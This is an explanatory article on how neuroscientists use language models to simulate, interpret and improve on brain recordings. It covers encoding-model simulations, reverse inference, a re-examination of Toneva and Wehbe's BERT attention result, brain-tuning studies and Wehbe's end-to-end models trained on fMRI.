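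In one example, the researchers simulated an MEG experiment on how the brain combines two words, as in "red boat". The original experiment used 25 nouns, six colour adjectives and six non-words, while the simulation used more than 147,000 phrases. For each voxel, the researchers replaced the first word of a phrase with a non-word and measured how much the predicted response changed. They took a large change to mean that the voxel depends on both words. The simulation identified the two areas that the original study had found, in the left anterior temporal lobe and the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, as well as several others. A second simulation, which compared concrete with abstract words, reproduced the reported effect in only some regions.

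A simulation using a recurrent network whose units work on different timescales failed to reproduce how the brain forgets context. Hsiang-Yun Sherry Chien and Christopher Honey had scrambled the paragraphs of a story and measured how quickly each brain region stopped responding to the unrelated paragraph that came before. Some regions take longer than others to build up context, but all of them forgot it at a similar rate. In the simulation, auditory cortex forgot quickly, while higher regions such as the precuneus forgot slowly.

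The researchers looked for the cause inside the network and found that each unit lost old context at a rate tied to its timescale. As a simplified example, suppose the trace of old context in a unit shrinks as e^(−t/T), where t is the number of words since the context changed and T is the unit's timescale. After 20 words, a unit with T = 5 retains about 2% of the old context, and a unit with T = 50 retains about 67%. An encoding model only adds up weighted units, so if slow units best predict the precuneus, the simulated precuneus has to lose old context slowly too, regardless of how fast the real one does.

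They also tested whether the network could discard context that had become useless. They cut the story into fixed-length chunks and had the network predict the words of a paragraph either after the wrong chunks or with no preceding text. It predicted better with no preceding text, so it was using the wrong context even though ignoring it would have improved its predictions. When they cut the story at real sentence and paragraph boundaries instead, the wrong context helped, presumably because it still held clues about the story. The network has no explicit way to clear its memory when the subject changes, whereas people's brains apparently do something similar to that.

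The encoding model had passed the usual test: the researchers simulated only voxels whose activity it predicted significantly in a story it was not trained on. In an ordinary story, the context rarely becomes useless all at once, so a network that can't discard earlier context loses little accuracy. The scrambled story revealed this fault, but the researchers noticed it only because Chien and Honey had already run the experiment on people, and without that comparison the simulation's result would have looked like a discovery about the brain.

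Jain and colleagues therefore use simulation to prepare experiments on people, not to replace them. They advise first checking that the network handles the property being studied. In the work on phrases, for instance, the network's lower layers barely reacted when the researchers removed distant words, so those layers could not show whether the brain reacts. When a simulation's results differ from people's, researchers can try to repair the network, perhaps by training it on a task that rewards forgetting, and then test it again. Even a repaired network could not show whether a brain region is necessary for a task, or exactly how that region works.

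The gaps that Zhou and colleagues describe also limit experiments on simulated brains. A simulated brain can respond only to what the language model represents. If GPT-2 XL doesn't represent part of what readers understand about a quarrel, an experiment on the simulated responses will find no region that responds to that part.

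## Using brain recordings to interpret and improve language models

Researchers know little about what the numbers inside a language model represent, but they know something about what certain brain regions do. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) therefore reversed the usual comparison in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, using brain recordings to interpret the network.

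They start from the premise that experiments have established what some brain regions respond to. If a network layer predicts activity in one of these regions on unseen text, the layer and the region share information. The region's known function is then a clue to the information in the layer.

For the first premise they relied on a 2011 experiment in which people heard either disconnected words or longer pieces of a story. Some regions, including parts of the temporal lobe, responded consistently across people in both cases. Others, including the precuneus and the angular gyrus, did so only when the words formed sentences or paragraphs. So if a layer predicts activity in the precuneus, it probably contains information about a stretch of text, not just single words.

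### The risk of reverse inference

The last step of this argument is a form of what neuroscientists call reverse inference. Suppose that counting objects activates a certain region, and that another study found the same region active when people talk to themselves silently. This doesn't show that people talk to themselves while counting, because the region may take part in both activities for different reasons.

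Activity in a brain region is stronger evidence of a mental process when the region is more selective for that process. Suppose half of all tasks involve silent speech, and a region is active in 80% of those tasks and in 40% of the others. The region is then active with silent speech in 40% of all tasks and without it in 20%. Seeing the region active raises the probability of silent speech only from 50% to 67%, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) is about 0.67.

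Toneva and Wehbe interpreted a match between a layer and a brain region only if it met one of two conditions. The first is that the region's function is well studied and researchers have some confidence that the region does the same thing in a task like theirs. The second is that researchers show within a single experiment that the layer and a specific process account for an overlapping part of the region's activity.

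They tested the second condition on a case where they already knew the answer. An embedding from ELMo, the recurrent network, is likely to contain information about a word's length and part of speech. To measure how much the embedding and word length overlap in what they predict, they predicted MEG activity from each separately and from both together. If the embedding's accuracy is 10 points above chance, word length's is 8, and the two together reach 11, then 10 + 8 − 11 = 7 points are shared. They found an overlap with word length over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, and with part of speech towards the front of the head at around 200 milliseconds. Both results fit earlier experiments.

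The second condition is safer because it doesn't require a region to do the same thing in two different experiments. But someone has to label the process first, and the authors used brain recordings partly because high-level meaning is so hard to label. Their findings about context depend on the first condition.

### What four networks hold about context

Toneva and Wehbe compared four networks using the fMRI recordings of eight people reading the Harry Potter chapter. Besides ELMo, they used BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words; Transformer-XL, a 19-layer transformer that carries information forward from earlier stretches of text; and a version of the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) that represents a passage largely by averaging.

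When the authors gave each network the ten most recent words, the representations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in both groups of regions. USE's representation predicted much less, and mostly in the regions that respond only to longer text. They concluded that USE keeps only long-range information, while the other three also keep information about recent words. This is plausible because those three learned at least partly by predicting individual words. However, the conclusion about USE depends on a failure to predict, which may only reflect the limits of a linear fit.

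They then varied the amount of text. With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers predicted brain activity best in all three multi-layer networks. The deepest layers improved quickly up to about ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew, which is what its designers intended. These comparisons are more reliable than those between networks, because they change only one thing within the same network. The authors warn against ranking different networks by their scores, since networks may organise the same information differently.

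### Removing learned attention

The most surprising result came from changing BERT. In a transformer, attention determines how much each word contributes to the new representation of another word. The network computes a score s for every word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Training shapes these scores, so a verb's representation might draw heavily on its subject and hardly at all on a nearby adjective. Toneva and Wehbe set the matrices that produce the scores to zero in one layer. This gave every word equal weight, so with ten words, each contributed a tenth. They did this to one layer at a time, left the rest of BERT alone and did not retrain it. They also replaced the matrix that transforms the words before averaging with one that leaves them unchanged, so the experiment removed more of what the layer had learned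 than just its attention weights.

They expected this to make each layer worse at predicting brain activity, and it did in most of the deeper layers. But prediction improved in layers 1 to 6 for contexts of up to 25 words. They then asked whether the same change would make BERT better at language.

They tested it on 13 types of sentence that require agreement between words. In one type, BERT has to assign "is" a higher probability than "are" in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", where the verb agrees with "game" rather than the closer noun, "guard". The paper reports that the altered models did significantly better than the original on 8 of the 13 types, and about equally well on 4 of the other 5.

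But no single model achieved those eight gains. In the paper's main table, four come from the model with layer 6 altered, two from the one with layer 2 altered, and two from the one with layer 1 altered. Someone who wanted a better BERT would have to choose one of them, and each also lost accuracy on some sentence types. Comparing each altered model with the original, using the accuracies in the paper and its supplement, gives a much less favourable picture:

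| Layer altered | Brain prediction from that layer | Sentence types better / equal / worse | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved | 4 / 2 / 7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Improved | 4 / 4 / 5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Improved | 6 / 2 / 5 | −1.1 |
| 4 | Improved | 2 / 3 / 8 | −3.3 |
| 5 | Improved | 2 / 0 / 11 | −3.5 |
| 6 | Improved | 7 / 2 / 4 | +0.3 |
| 11 | Worsened | 1 / 1 / 11 | −2.3 |

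The counts include differences too small to be significant, and the averages give every sentence type equal weight. Even so, altering layer 5 improved brain prediction but harmed grammar more than altering layer 11 did, although the authors used layer 11 as their example of a change that harms both. Across these seven models, better brain prediction is a poor guide to better grammar. This may be because the brain comparison used the altered layer's own output, while the grammar test used the whole network, whose later layers had been trained on that layer's original output.

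When Wehbe presented the result at MIT in 2023, someone in the audience asked why researchers should involve the brain at all, since anyone who already has the altered models can easily test them directly on language tasks. Wehbe agreed that the brain comparison saves no computation, but replied that she and Toneva would never have thought of this change without it. On this view, brain recordings are a source of ideas about networks, much as they had led her to a bug in her own code in 2014. The claim is reasonable, but one example can't show how often such ideas turn out to be good.

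Another common way to find out what a network contains is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a labelled property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's internal states. A probe gives a more specific answer than a brain region can, but only about properties that someone has thought to label. Neither probes nor brain recordings show whether the network uses the information they find. To test that, researchers change part of the network and see what happens to its output. Unlike probes, brain recordings may reveal that a layer holds something relevant to human comprehension before anyone has a name for it, but the answer is only as precise as neuroscientists' knowledge of the brain region. The attention experiment was itself an intervention, and the grammar tests, rather than the brain recordings, showed how the change affected BERT's use of language.

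### Training language models on brain recordings

A more direct way to use brain recordings is to train a network on them. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, fine-tuned BERT to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading the Harry Potter chapter. For each fMRI image, BERT received the 20 words the person had just read. The training changed BERT's internal weights as well as the final linear function.

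The fine-tuned models predicted fMRI activity on unseen parts of the chapter better than the original BERT, especially in language regions. To check that BERT had not just adapted to one person's brain, the researchers fine-tuned it on the person whose activity was easiest to predict and then froze it. They fitted only a new linear function for each of the other people, and the frozen model still predicted their activity better than the original did. Training on MEG before fMRI helped for some people but made no difference or did harm for others.

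Schwartz and colleagues tested two of the fine-tuned models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Most scores rose very slightly, while scores for judging how similar two sentences are fell slightly. They concluded only that the training did no harm and "may or may not" have helped. In 2023 Wehbe said the team had made BERT a better model of the brain but not yet a better AI model.

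Toneva, who now runs her own group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, has continued this work without Wehbe and calls it "brain-tuning". In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva used networks that take in sound instead of text. Earlier work had found that such networks match the brain's language regions mostly because of low-level features of speech, so they had more room to improve. The team tuned three of them on fMRI recordings from people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The match with language regions rose by about 30% for two of the networks, and for all three it came to depend less on low-level features. The tuned networks also did better on nearly every test, including recognising words and transcribing speech, but did not consistently improve at recognising emotion.

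This study has a control that the 2019 one lacked. The team also tuned the networks on the same fMRI data in shuffled blocks, so that the recordings no longer matched the sounds, and the gains did not appear. Such controls matter because shuffled recordings have sometimes reproduced much of the benefit that other studies attributed to brain data, as Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. The improvement in Moussa and colleagues' networks is therefore fairly convincing, but it is less clear that the networks became better at understanding meaning. Moussa and colleagues argue that they did, because the largest gains came on the two tasks that also benefited from tuning on a text model. However, one of those tasks is identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.

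Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, then tuned speech networks on brain recordings from three people at once. The tuned networks needed only a fifth as much fMRI data from a new person to match that person's brain activity as well as the original networks did. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on fMRI can also improve predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain.

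For text models, the best evidence comes from making the match worse. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to keep predicting words while losing whatever helped to predict fMRI activity. They attached a layer to each network that learned to predict the recordings, and adjusted the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. They trained control models the same way, but with the fMRI images in the wrong order. Overall, the models trained to match brain activity less well did worse than the controls on a benchmark of more than 200 language datasets, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker.

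Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading, in line with the feature-discovery argument, is that the features that help to predict brain activity are also useful for language tasks, so a network that has had to discard them will do worse whether or not it worked like a brain. They also trained models to match the brain better, and these consistently outperformed the controls. But the controls had been through training designed to remove information, and the brain-tuned models did better than the original, untuned models in most settings but not all. For text models, the evidence that brain data improve language ability is better than it was in 2019 but still not strong.

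The evidence that tuning improves brain prediction is much stronger. Ying and colleagues used fMRI of four people watching the television series *Friends* to tune nine networks that process video, sound and text, the largest with 104 billion parameters. They trained only a small set of added weights, and prediction improved in all nine networks. In the network they studied most closely, the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity for an unseen season rose from 0.287 to 0.322, using the same kind of linear readout before and after tuning. They did not test whether the networks became better at anything else.

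### Letting the brain choose the features

Wehbe regards it as a limitation that fine-tuning starts with a network that has already learned another task. A network learns features that are good for the task it was trained on, such as predicting the next word or classifying objects, so language models are not neutral sources of features, though researchers sometimes treat them that way. The training objective is therefore a hypothesis about what the brain represents. Researchers who use only such networks may miss something that the brain represents but the objective doesn't require.

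Her alternative is the end-to-end model, which starts with random weights and learns only by predicting brain activity. She described the idea as a bet. To predict a reader's brain activity perfectly, a model would have to predict the response to a metaphor, a surprise or an unstated implication, which would require it to have learned something about how people understand language. Researchers could then examine the model to find out what it had learned. In 2019 she and her colleagues had too little data to try this for language, so they fine-tuned BERT instead.

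End-to-end modelling removes the assumption that the brain's features are the ones that suit some other task. She called it "assumption free", which is a little too strong, since someone still has to choose the network's architecture, the material people see or read, and the brain regions to predict.

It has worked better in vision, where Wehbe and Meenakshi Khosla had fMRI recordings of people who viewed up to 10,000 photographs, three times each. They trained separate networks to predict activity in four brain areas known for responding to faces, bodies, written words and places. The networks predicted this activity about as well as leading image-recognition networks did. The parts of an image that most activated each network's outputs were mainly heads for the face area, signboards for the word area and windows for the place area, though nobody had given the networks any labels.

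Wehbe saw a problem with this result. If the face area simply switches on for faces and off for everything else, its activity only labels each image as face or non-face, and the network has merely learned to detect faces from those labels. She and Khosla therefore retrained the network without any images containing faces. It still responded most strongly to faces, which it had never seen. The face area must therefore respond more strongly to some objects without faces than to others, and these differences must carry information about the shapes that make up a face. Khosla and Wehbe (2026) are slightly more cautious in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, where they write that the selectivity is "mostly maintained" when they leave out images of an area's preferred category.

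The network trained on the face area was also better at identifying faces than the networks trained on the other areas, and Wehbe took this as a sign that brain data could help build better AI. But it did not beat the best face-recognition systems. Ying and colleagues note more generally that, on public benchmarks, networks trained from scratch on brain data still don't outperform models built on large pretrained networks.

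The obvious remedy is more data, and Wehbe is now interested in combining data from many people. In 2026 she told the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science that AI models had become powerful by training on vast amounts of data instead of for one narrow task, and asked whether the same approach could work for brains. A "brain foundation model" would learn from many people performing many tasks. It could then be a starting point for understanding an individual patient, who may not be able to spend long in a scanner.

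Other researchers are already building models under this name. *Large Connectome Model* (2025), for example, describes one trained on fMRI data from about 10,000 people. But scale alone may not provide what Wehbe is looking for. Ying and colleagues cite evidence that models trained only on brain recordings, without the material people were seeing or hearing, mainly learn the brain's own ongoing activity rather than how it responds to the world. A model of how the brain makes meaning would probably need both the recordings and that material.

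It would also need to cover more than language. In the same interview, Wehbe described recent work on people watching films, where the dialogue sometimes concerns what is on screen and sometimes doesn't, as when two characters in a coffee shop discuss something that isn't there. She and her colleagues are finding that some brain regions combine what people see and hear, while others seem to shift towards whichever matters more at that moment. Ying and colleagues' results are somewhat similar, since tuning their main network on brain activity made it rely more on sound and mix information from the senses more. But this shows what helps a network predict brain activity, and the brain itself may combine sight and sound quite differently.
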